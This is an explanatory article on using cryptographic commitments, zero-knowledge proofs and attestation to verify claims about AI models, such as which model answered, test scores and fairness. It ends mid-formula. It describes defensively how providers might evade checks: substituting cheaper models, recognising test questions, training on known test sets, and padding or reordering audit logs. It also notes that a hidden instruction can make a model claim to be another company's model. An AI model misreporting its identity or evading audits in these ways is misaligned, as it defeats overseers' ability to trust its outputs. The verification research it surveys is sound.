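# Audit by proof: what cryptographic certificates can and cannot show about AI systems

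## What does it mean to audit an AI system by proof?

Audit by proof is a way of checking claims about artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A company that builds or runs a system makes a precise statement about it and attaches a certificate, which is cryptographic evidence that outsiders can check without seeing the model or the data behind it. The company is the prover, and whoever checks the certificate is the verifier. The idea draws on research since the 1980s into mathematical proofs that keep information secret, and on a more recent debate about how the public can hold those responsible for automated decisions to account.

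Suppose a health insurer uses a machine-learning model to approve or deny claims. Regulators want to know whether the model treats similar patients alike. A customer whose claim was denied wants to know whether the insurer applied the same rules to everyone else. The insurer will not show the model because competitors could copy it, dishonest clinics could study it to learn which bills get through, and someone might recover parts of the patient records used to train it.

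The regulator could take the insurer's word. It could send in an inspector under a confidentiality agreement, an arrangement that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out for the leading AI companies. It could also submit invented insurance claims and see how the model decides them. But an inspector sees the model only on the day of the visit and cannot show a customer that the same model decided a case three months later. Outside tests have the same limitation, because the insurer can change the model afterwards. Certificates are an attempt to show that the model the regulator checked is the one that decided the customer's case.

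### Verifiable claims

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of a workshop in April 2019. By the time of the workshop, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether any of them followed their own. The report draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers' trust in an aircraft depends on the technologies, laws and institutions around it and owes little to the manufacturer's publicity. It proposes that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood others can assess with evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than mathematical proof. The report's sample claims range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a general promise to act in line with society's interests,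 which would be much harder for an outsider to check.

The report sorts the means of supporting such claims into three groups:

- Institutional mechanisms shape people's incentives and make their conduct more visible. Examples are third-party audits, exercises in which a "red team" attacks a system to find its flaws, rewards for reporting bias or safety problems, and the sharing of incident reports.
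- Software mechanisms give evidence about a particular system. They include audit trails, tools for interpreting a model's workings, and machine-learning methods that protect privacy.
- Hardware mechanisms concern the physical machines: secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and public funding so that academics can afford to test what industry asserts.

None of the report's ten recommendations mentions zero-knowledge proofs, the main tool of audit by proof. Secure hardware comes closest.

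Brundage and colleagues also wrote that some important claims can't be verified, and that verification alone would not make developers behave responsibly. Narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but the public mostly cares about the general ones. The insurer may be able to demonstrate that its model agreed with doctors in 95% of a set of old cases, but it would be harder to show that the model is safe for patients. A verifiable claim may also go unverified because nobody asks, and a claim found to be false may have no consequences for whoever made it if the people it harmed lack the power to force a correction.

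### Showing that a decision followed a fixed rule

The cryptographic version of the idea predates the 2020 report. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) asked how an agency or company could show that it decides every case by one rule, announced or at least recorded beforehand, while keeping the rule itself secret. They called this property procedural regularity. Kroll had worked out the underlying protocol in a 2015 doctoral dissertation, also called *Accountable Algorithms*, and later attended the 2019 workshop. Other researchers applied the same tools to harder cases of government secrecy. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* covers court-approved surveillance, and *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* covers government records that must obey secret rules.

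Kroll and colleagues began by criticizing transparency. Publishing source code helps little with machine learning, because the code contains the learning method, not the rule derived from the data. Some systems update themselves after every query, so any disclosure is immediately out of date. And a person who has read the whole rule still cannot tell whether the agency used it in their own case. Kroll and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to check that a decision followed from a rule, and two cryptographic tools make this possible.

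A commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. Suppose for a moment that the insurer's entire model is one secret number, a threshold *t*: it pays any bill up to *t* dollars and denies the rest. The insurer picks a long random number *r*, computes *c* = H(*t*, *r*), and publishes *c*. Here H is a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns an input of any length into a short, random-looking string. Two properties make *c* useful:

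- It is hiding, which means that nobody can work out *t* from *c*. The random number is essential to this. Without it, a curious customer could hash every whole number up to 100,000 and see which one gives *c*.
- It is binding, which means that the insurer cannot later pretend to have sealed a different threshold. It would need a second pair of numbers with the same hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a feasible way of finding one.

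To open the commitment the insurer hands over *t* and *r*, and anyone can recompute the hash.

Sealing the envelope does not, on its own, stop the insurer from putting gibberish inside or refusing to open it when a court asks. The court could then assume the worst, as courts do when a party destroys evidence, but by then the insurer will have been deciding cases for years.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the insurer prove something about the contents without opening the envelope. Suppose the insurer has denied a bill of $1,800 and wants to convince the customer that it knows a *t* and an *r* such that *c* = H(*t*, *r*) and 1,800 is greater than *t*. The commitment, the bill and the denial make up the public statement. The numbers *t* and *r* are the private witness, the information that makes the statement true. A proof system for such statements must have three properties. Completeness means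 that an honest prover with a true statement can convince an honest verifier. Soundness means that a prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

That truth can itself reveal information, because zero knowledge limits what the proof leaks but not what the decisions leak. The customer now knows that the threshold is below $1,800, and a few hundred customers who compared their letters could estimate it quite closely.

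The words "I know" in the insurer's statement matter because the insurer has to prove that it holds a suitable threshold and *r*, not merely that they exist. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) illustrates the difference with SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit outputs. There are twice as many 257-bit inputs as outputs, so two inputs with the same hash must exist, and anyone can prove this without being able to produce them. Similarly, if the insurer's *r* is longer than the hash, then for almost any threshold there is some *r* that would give *c*, so a proof of existence alone would be worthless.

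A verifier can be convinced without seeing the secret. In a common teaching example, a colour-blind verifier doubts that two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, are different. The verifier holds them behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they changed places. A prover who sees the colours is always right. If the balls were the same colour, the prover would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times running is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The verifier is then convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red, and has learned nothing else from the answers, having known each correct answer in advance. Many practical systems replace the conversation with a single file that any number of verifiers can check later, with a hash function supplying the unpredictable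 questions.

Kroll and colleagues combine the two tools. The decision-maker publishes a commitment A to its rule, a commitment B to the data in a particular case, and a commitment C to the outcome. It then proves in zero knowledge that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed outcome. If A is the same string in every case, everyone faced the same rule. If A appeared in a newspaper before the cases arose, nobody tailored the rule to a person. A court can still order the decision-maker to reveal what it committed to.

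The proposal's worked example is the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and programming errors led the State Department to announce wrong results in the 2012 lottery. Nobody could check the draw by rerunning it, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, and publishing the list of applicants would have violated their privacy. Under the proposal, the department would commit to its software well before the draw, and also to every application. It would take a random starting value from a source such as a public ceremony, then prove that the software, run on those applications and that value, produces the announced winners.

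The scheme has a flaw, acknowledged in a footnote to the article. The department could add applications from invented people and, if one of them won, give the visa to anyone it chose. The proof would still check out, because it covers only the applications in the envelope. Showing that those applications are the real ones takes further techniques, which the article proposes borrowing from research on electronic voting. The article also makes clear that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. The insurer could prove that it applied one threshold to every customer even if no doctor would defend that threshold.

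If the insurer uses machine learning, it can commit to the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training produces, instead of a threshold. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the provider publishes a commitment to the weights and then proves that it used them to compute a given answer. The mathematics is the same as for the threshold, but the calculation is much longer. Learning that the rule stayed fixed is less reassuring, though, because nobody wrote the rule that the weights embody. Kroll and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to name the properties they want from a learned rule, and the decision-maker could then prove that the rule has them. One of their examples is that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. To prove this, the decision-maker runs the software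 twice, and the proof covers both runs.

Hardware attestation also supports statements of this sort. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that the operator cannot read or alter, and the chip signs a record of which code ran and on what. The word "certificate" covers both hardware attestations and zero-knowledge proofs, but a verifier who accepts an attestation relies on the chip's maker and the machine's physical security, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies only on cryptographic assumptions.

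### Six kinds of claim

Technical surveys classify certificates by the step of the process they cover. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of a model's answers, of its training, and of some property of the training. Balan and colleagues list six stages, from checking the raw data to removing a person's data from a finished model, and knew of no system that linked proofs across all of them. Every item on these lists is a computation. Regulators' questions go beyond these computations, and it helps to order them by how far they are from a single run of the program.

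| Kind of claim | The insurer's version | Can the insurer state it as a computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran | "The model we committed to in January scored your claim." | Yes |
| What code ran | "Our software denied every claim scoring below 0.7 and made no exceptions." | Yes |
| How the model scored on given data | "It agreed with doctors in at least 95% of these 10,000 past cases." | Yes, once the cases and the doctors' verdicts are fixed |
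| How the developer trained it | "We trained it on these records, by this procedure, without postcodes." | Yes, once the records are fixed |
| How it will behave on new cases | "It will agree with doctors in at least 95% of next year's cases." | Only with an assumption about next year's cases |
| What its use does to people | "Our denials do not harm patients." | Only with outside measurements and assumptions about cause |

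A proof about a model alone would not reveal what the code around it does. For example, a model may only score insurance claims, while ordinary software turns the scores into denials. That software could contain an instruction to deny any claim above $50,000, whatever its score. Commercial AI systems have many such parts, including input and output filters. Proofs of a model's answers are also still mostly confined to research. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of four AI vendors, found none that offered them as a product.

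A test score is a computation. The insurer claims that *f*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* for at least 9,500 of the 10,000 test cases in the audit dataset, where *f* is the committed model, *xᵢ* is the *i*-th case and *yᵢ* is the doctors' verdict on it. A proof can cover this claim because everything in it is either public or committed. The proof doesn't show whether the doctors were right, since their verdicts are inputs to the computation.

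Training is a computation too, though a vastly longer one. It takes a dataset, a procedure and some random numbers, and returns weights.

Commitments also link these claims. If the string in the test certificate matches the string in the certificate for a customer's denial, the customer knows that the model that passed the test also decided the case, which the inspector could not show. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) describes a scheme of this kind built on secure hardware, in which users could check the certificates they receive against a public registry of audited systems. The paper counts this as an open problem, partly because companies may change their models more often than auditors can examine them.

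An insurer can prove how its AI system scored on past claims, but not how it will score on next year's, which don't exist yet. If the new claims resemble the old ones, statistics gives a likely range for future performance, but no calculation on the old data can establish that they will.

There are two partial ways around this. One is to prove a property for every input in a mathematically defined set, including inputs nobody has yet submitted. Researchers have used this approach to study the safety of neural networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft, but Reuel and colleagues note that such methods remain largely untested on advanced models and quickly become too complex as models grow. The other is to attach a proof to each decision as it happens, as in the test that swaps the applicant's gender, instead of predicting future decisions. This works only for properties that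 a computer can check on the spot, which rules out a property such as "a competent doctor would agree with this denial".

Claims of that last sort depend on a judgment or measurement that comes from outside the computer, which theorists call an oracle. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that there is no general method for checking such claims in zero knowledge, even if the verifier may take as long as the original computation did. A secret drug illustrates their argument. Suppose the result of every laboratory test on every possible molecule is set at random, and the prover claims that some molecule passes every test. A cheat could pick any molecule and fake its results. The verifier can detect this only by asking the laboratory for that molecule's true results, and it must name the molecule to ask. So a verifier who can catch cheats will also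 learn an honest prover's secret.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all such claims, but a particular check with more structure than a random table might still allow a private proof. Alternatively, if the oracle digitally signs each answer, the prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds signed answers supporting its claim, because checking this is an ordinary computation. For the insurer, a doctor would read the patient's file and sign a verdict. The customer's employer, for example, could then check that a signed verdict backs the denial without seeing the file. The signature shows only who gave the verdict, so the verifier has to trust the doctor to judge correctly and sign only genuine verdicts, and also to guard the signing key.

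Signatures help least with claims about how the model affects people. Reuel and colleagues classify the study of a system's downstream effects as assessment, separate from the claims they hope to verify. In the insurer's case, for example, a hospital could sign a record stating that a patient's operation took place four months late. But to conclude that the denial caused the delay, someone must also estimate when the operation would have taken place if the insurer had paid, and no hospital has a record of that.

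## How can a provider prove which model gave an answer?

Many companies that use AI do not run the models themselves. Suppose the insurer rents a large language model from an outside provider. It sends each patient's file to the provider's interface and gets back a recommendation to approve or deny. The insurer pays for a particular model but receives only text, and a cheaper model can also write plausible text.

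*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the common ways a provider can save money without telling anyone. The provider can answer with a smaller or older model when its servers are busy, store the weights at lower precision (quantization), skip some of the model's layers, cut off the start of a long prompt, shorten the model's hidden reasoning, or send back a stored answer to a similar question.

Evaluators have the same problem as customers, because a provider could serve them the full model and everybody else a cheaper one. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that participants at the verification workshop gave this problem a lot of attention. They also thought developers had a reason to want a solution, since proof of which model is running would expose tampering by an insider or intruder.

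### What the text reveals

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the writing of four models from that of their quantized versions. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than chance, although earlier researchers had reached about 98% with the same method on unrelated models. Asking the models what they were did not help much either. They usually named their family and developer correctly, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction often made them claim to be another company's model.

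A provider can also try to defeat the tests by sending only a fraction of requests to the cheap model, which makes the substitution harder to detect statistically, or by recognising well-known test questions and answering those with the real model. Cai and colleagues found that stronger tests are possible when the interface reveals the probability the model gave to each word, but many interfaces do not.

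A newer method is better at detecting providers that substitute another model for only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for harmless differences in settings, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. The company tried it on 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, the test had a median 99% probability of catching a provider that substituted 10% of its answers. It wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits. But in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never caught 10% substitution and caught 25% substitution only 7% of the time. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so the test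 can't be used on models whose weights are secret.

In these experiments the researchers staged the substitutions themselves, so the results show how hard cheating is to detect, not how often it happens.

### From weights to a proof

The provider could simply sign each answer, much as mail servers sign email. But a signature is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect, as Song points out. A proof of inference ties the answer to the weights instead. (Inference means running a trained model.) The provider goes through these steps:

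1. It commits to the weights and publishes the commitment.
2. It runs the model on a request and keeps a record of all the numbers calculated along the way, called the trace.
3. It writes each layer of the model as a set of equations that the trace must satisfy.
4. It produces a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment, and a trace that satisfies every equation and ends in the given answer.
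5. It sends the proof to the customer, who checks it against the request, the answer and the commitment.

A toy layer shows what the equations look like. Its inputs are 12 and 7 and its secret weights are 25 and 100, so it computes 25 × 12 + 100 × 7 = 1,000. To keep the numbers small, it then divides by 16 and rounds down, which gives 62. The multiplication and addition form an equation. For the rounding, the prover supplies a result *y* and a remainder *r*, and shows that 1,000 = 16*y* + *r* and that *r* lies between 0 and 15. Without the limit on *r*, a dishonest prover could claim *y* = 60 and *r* = 40. A limit isn't an equation, so the prover shows that *r* appears in a public table of the 16 permitted values.

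Language models also rely on nonlinear functions, which additions and multiplications cannot easily express. One of these is softmax, which uses exponentials and a division to turn a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. Provers handle such functions with more tables, and the look-ups are slow. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper mainly about proofs of training, gives timings for four models with between one and two billion weights. Multiplying by the weights took 4 to 6 of the 41 to 59 seconds in total, while softmax alone took 56 to 64% of the time. On an ordinary chip, the multiplications usually take most of the time.

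Low-precision arithmetic reduces the computation needed to run a model but makes its answers hard to prove. A graphics processor (GPU) rounds numbers with almost no extra work, whereas the prover has to justify every rounding. The results also depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The order can change with how many requests the GPU is handling at once, so the same model may answer the same question differently. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that one changed token (a word or piece of a word) changes every token after it. Most proof systems therefore replace the model with an integer version in which the designers have fixed every rounding in advance.

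Integers also cause a problem, because proof systems calculate modulo a prime number *p*, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If *p* were 101, then 1,000 and 91 would satisfy the same equations, because they differ by 9 × 101, and a cheat could use the wrong one. Earlier systems avoided this with primes of about 250 bits, which are large enough for any number in the model but slow to calculate with. Solberg's system, Sable, uses a prime close to 2³¹. A single sum inside a language model can reach 2²⁹ or 2³⁰, so Solberg had to show for each equation that nothing in it could wrap around.

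Checking the proof takes far less work than running the model. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two 5,000 × 5,000 tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. Redoing the multiplication takes 125 billion small multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, *r*, and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes 75 million. If any entry of *C* is wrong, the two results match with probability at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the number of values each entry of *r* can take.

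A customer who can't see the weights cannot directly check which model gave an answer. Sable uses sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a whole multiplication to a claim about one random mixture of the entries in each table. The prover must then prove that the value of each mixture matches the data it committed to. To make this possible, it first lengthens the data with an error-correcting code, so that the encoded versions of any two different sets of data differ in at least half of their positions. It commits to the encoded data with a tree of hashes, which lets it reveal a few positions without revealing the rest. A forger would have to pass checks at many random positions. In a zero-knowledge system, random padding ensures that the revealed positions disclose nothing about the weights.

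### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge proof that fits in a fairly small file and requires no back-and-forth between prover and verifier.

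The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters (weights). Maverick is a "mixture of experts" model. In some of its layers, a router sends each token to one of 128 expert sub-networks, and a shared expert processes every token. Only about 17 billion parameters are active for each token. FlashProve's trace contains only the experts that ran, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026). The proof covers the router's choice but hides which expert it chose. The prover loads the weights onto the GPU in segments, so it needs only one card with 80 GB of memory, plus about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

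Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and 孙 give these measurements, which the team made on one H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, with 24 processor cores:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | 39 minutes |
| Proving one request on its own | 58 seconds |
| Proving 24 requests together | 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens a second |
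| Storing the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof, without a GPU | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | roughly 70 to 95 times as much |

The speed of 110 tokens a second counts every token in each request, including those in the prompt. By default, a proof checks only the first token of the answer, showing that the committed model gives that token the highest score. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. In that mode, FlashProve processed about 39 reply tokens a second.

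The comparison with ordinary inference uses vLLM, a popular program for serving models, which ran Maverick at 8-bit precision on eight H100s. Larger batches would help only a little. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* a speed of 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64 requests, and batches of that size were unreliable on 80 GB cards.

Even so, proofs of inference have become much faster. In 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove an inference in just under 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion parameters. In 2025 *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a system that proved an inference by the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds without a GPU. The only earlier proof of Maverick, by a system called VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens and filled 93.6 GB. Checking it took 17.7 hours. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine, so part of the difference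 comes from the hardware.

Sable, which came out in the same month as FlashProve, proves 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents, and covers every token of the reply. But its proof isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs and recommends the system for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, though not the model's architecture, and its commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests at 24 per batch.

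FlashProve has other limits. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens, or around 750 English words, and many patients' files are longer. It doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that most services use to vary their answers. If a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes as complete. Proofs also arrive after the answers, so a customer could act on a tampered answer before discovering the problem. The team has machine-checked proofs of the protocol but does not promise that the running code matches them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic called the work "intermediate progress". Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

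Song's more basic objection is that FlashProve proves the answers of an integer version of the model, not the 16-bit version that providers serve. In tests on two sets of text, the integer version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. An honest provider that served the 16-bit model could therefore be unable to prove some of its answers.

A provider could serve the integer version, as Solberg intends. This may not make the answers much worse, since Sable's integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Song instead leaves the served model unchanged and checks randomly chosen pieces of its calculation, allowing for rounding errors. That system is at an earlier stage, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

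### Spot checks

Few providers would prove every answer when each proof costs 70 times as much as the answer itself, but they could prove a random sample. If the provider substitutes a fraction σ of its answers and the insurer picks *k* answers at random, the chance that at least one of them is a substitute is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. With 1% of answers substituted and 300 proofs, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

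The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of answers, provided that total is much larger than the sample. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about 48 minutes to produce 300 proofs and more than three months to prove a million answers. Rarer cheating requires a larger sample, and it takes about 3,000 proofs to have the same chance of catching a provider that substitutes one answer in a thousand.

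The calculation works only if the provider fixes its answers before anyone chooses the sample. Every evening, the provider could publish a commitment to the day's requests and answers, and the insurer would then pick 300 of them. A provider that knew the selection in advance would use the real model only for those 300. If it could still edit the list afterwards, it would rerun those requests on the real model and swap in the new answers. The insurer also has to compare the list with the answers it received, and treat a missing proof as a failed one.

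The random numbers should come from outside the provider. If a hash of the list chose the sample, the provider could keep reordering the list until the sample missed every substitute, which would take about 20 attempts on average. Song accounts for such retrying when choosing pieces of a calculation to check. If half of the calculation is bad, 105 random pieces all miss the bad half with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds with probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹. But Song's default settings accept a provider that skips slightly less than half of the calculation.

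If the list covers many customers, the provider can also pad it with invented requests, much as the State Department could have added invented applicants to the visa lottery. Adding nine invented requests with genuine answers for every real one would cut the substituted share from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of detection from 95% to 26%.

FlashProve's default check complicates this calculation in two more ways. First, at the error rates above, an honest provider serving the 16-bit model would fail 20 to 28 of 300 checks, which would hide the three failures expected from 1% substitution. Second, a substitute passes if its first token matches the real model's choice. If that happened half the time, 300 proofs would have about a 78% chance of catching the provider, not 95%.

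### What the customer learns

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produce this answer to this request, but not that the committed model wrote the answer first. A provider could draft the text with a cheaper model and then run the committed model over it. Song accepts this as legitimate if every token passes the check.

The commitment also fixes only a set of numbers. If the model is secret, the customer must trust the provider's claim that those numbers are the advertised model. Evaluators can establish that connection by requiring proofs for the answers they test and publishing the commitment.

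The proof shows which model produced the answer, but not whether the answer is true or safe. If the model invents a medical guideline and recommends denying a claim because of it, the provider can still prove that the recommendation came from the model the insurer paid for.

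## How can a developer prove a test result on a hidden model?

A proof of inference covers just one of the many answers that go into a test score. Suppose the insurer has trained its own model to score claims and keeps the weights secret. It wants to convince a regulator that the model agrees with doctors in at least 95% of 10,000 past cases. The insurer can prove that the model produced each of the 10,000 answers, then prove that it counted the disagreements correctly.

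As before, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the committed model's decision on the *i*-th case and *yᵢ* is the doctors' verdict, now written as 1 for "approve" and 0 for "deny". On an audit dataset of *N* cases,

error rate = (1/*N*) × Σ |*yᵢ* − *f*(*xᵢ*)|

Each term is 0 where the model and the doctors agree and 1 where they disagree. With 430 disagreements, the error rate is 4.3%. The insurer can keep even that figure secret and prove only that the rate is at most 5%.

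The weights are the secret witness, and the cases, the verdicts and the 5% limit are public. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the general scheme. A valid proof shows that the committed model meets the 5% limit on these cases.

### The first general system

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration of such proofs for models in general. Earlier systems mostly worked for one type of model. The developer goes through four steps:

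1. It saves the model in a standard file format, and a program called ezkl turns the file into a long list of equations, like those for the toy layer above. This step also produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. It runs the model on every test case in the ordinary way and records the inputs and outputs.
3. It makes a proof for each case. Every proof carries a hash of the weights, so the developer cannot answer the easy cases with one model and the hard cases with another.
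4. It combines the proofs into one certificate.

Finally, the developer decides how much to disclose. If it publishes all the proofs with the model's outputs, anyone can work out the score. They can also work out figures the developer never advertised, such as the error rate for patients over 70, and a competitor could use the outputs to train a copy of the model. Alternatively, the developer can make a further proof that the score was calculated correctly, which reveals only the score. This takes more computation, and somebody has to check that the scoring program measures the right thing.

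South and colleagues timed one proof for each of several small models. The last column below multiplies each time by 10,000 to estimate how long an insurer would take to make that many proofs one after another. It excludes the time needed to combine them.

| Model | Parameters | One proof | 10,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 9 hours |
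| Small recurrent network (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 4 days |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 16 days |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 322 days |

Proofs take longer for the language model than for the image generator, even though the image generator has four times as many parameters, because proving time depends on how many operations a model performs. The language model's proving key alone filled 219 GB, and each proof covered only one token.

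Provers have become much faster since then. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove 10,000 answers from a model with 400 billion parameters in about 26 hours. The default check of the first token is enough if the model replies with a single token for "approve" or "deny". Tests with longer answers are harder to certify. For example, if the test asks for a computer program and the developer wants to keep that program secret, the developer must also prove what the program does when run. Alternatively, the developer can run the whole test inside trusted hardware and have the chip sign the score.

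### Committing before the test

A developer can get a valid certificate for a useless model. The insurer has the 10,000 cases and the doctors' verdicts, so it could train a model to memorise them. South and colleagues acknowledge that a model built to do well on a known test would pass all their checks but could be bad at everything else.

*zkLLMPoT* deals with this through the order of events. The auditor first names a measure and the range of results it will accept. The developer then commits to the weights. Only after that does the auditor reveal the test sequences *S*, and the developer proves that

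*v* = *L*(*f*(*S*))

where *L* is the measure and *v* is the result. By then the developer can no longer adjust the weights to suit *S*. The last three letters of the system's name stand for "proof of training", but the proof leaves out the training procedure and covers only how the finished model performs.

The default measure is the loss that developers use to train language models. It adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave beforehand to each token in a text, so a lower loss means better prediction. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average loss per token is log 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. In published results that the paper cites, further training on biomedical text cut the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could set a limit between the two to check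 whether a model described as medical had in fact had medical training.

Other measures change only the end of the calculation. The difference in loss between texts about two groups of people can serve as a fairness measure, and an unusually low loss on one patient's file suggests that the model memorised it.

Generating a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for the models with one to two billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second in either case. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer does this only once. All these figures are for a single sequence of 512 tokens. The researchers timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and added up the results, so a complete audit could take longer. At 50 seconds each, 300 sequences would take about four hours to prove.

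The commitment prevents the developer from tuning the model to the particular cases, but the developer can still prepare for similar ones. If the auditor draws its questions from a published collection, the developer can train on the whole collection. Each audit also reveals its questions, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version of the model. In the insurer's case, the regulator would need a supply of closed claims, with doctors' verdicts, that the insurer had never seen.

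### Fairness on a list of cases

Regulators also want to know whether the model treats groups of patients alike. Researchers have proposed many measures of this, some of which conflict. The simplest is the demographic parity gap, also called statistical parity, which compares approval rates:

gap = |P(approve | woman) − P(approve | man)|

On a dataset, the probabilities become fractions. If *c* is the number of a group's claims that were approved and *N* is the number it made, the gap is |*c*_women/*N*_women − *c*_men/*N*_men|. Suppose women made 6,000 claims and men made 4,000, and the model approves 4,920 of the women's claims and 3,160 of the men's. The approval rates are 82% and 79%, so the gap is three percentage points. To certify that the gap is at most five points, the insurer proves all 10,000 decisions, keeps running totals of the four counts, and proves that the resulting gap is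 within the limit.

Deleting gender from the patients' files would not guarantee a small gap, because other details in the data may be correlated with gender (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *FairZK*).

If the insurer published its commitment on 5 January and denies every claim that scores below 0.7, a valid certificate entitles the regulator to say this:

> The insurer knows a set of weights that matches its commitment of 5 January. A model with those weights and an approval threshold of 0.7 approves women's and men's claims in this dataset of 10,000 at rates that differ by at most five percentage points, using the gender recorded in the dataset.

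The regulator could not conclude from this that the insurer's model is fair, because the certificate covers gender but not age or race, and it compares how often the model approves claims, not whether it approves the right ones. A model that denied every claim would have a gap of zero between approval rates. A related measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among claims that deserved approval, but calculating it requires a dataset that includes the doctors' verdicts.

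The regulator's statement also covers only the listed claims. It does not establish whether the result would hold for new claims, or whether the decisions the insurer actually sent to customers came from the tested model.

### Fairness while the model is in service

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, extended the certificate to those decisions. Their system has three phases:

1. **Certification.** The insurer commits to a model and a dataset of its own choosing, and proves that the gap on that dataset is below a public limit.
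2. **Service.** A customer submits a signed claim and receives a signed decision. The customer then sends the auditor a hash of the claim, the decision and some random numbers. Nobody makes a proof at this stage, so the exchange takes only about a quarter of a second.
3. **Audit.** The insurer commits to its full list of claims and decisions and proves that the gap across the list is below the limit. The auditor then picks a random sample from each group. For every sampled decision, the insurer proves that the certified model made it and that the record matches the customer's hash.

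An insurer that chose a flattering dataset in the first phase would therefore have to pass again on its real customers. If the gap among them is eight points and the limit is five, it has to shift the measured gap by at least ε = 0.03, either by answering some customers with another model or by falsifying records. Changing one woman's decision moves the women's approval rate by only 1/*N*_women. So the share of women's records that it tampers with, plus the share of men's, must come to at least ε, and in at least one group the share must be ε/2 or more. If the auditor samples ν records from each group, the chance of catching the insurer is at least

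1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

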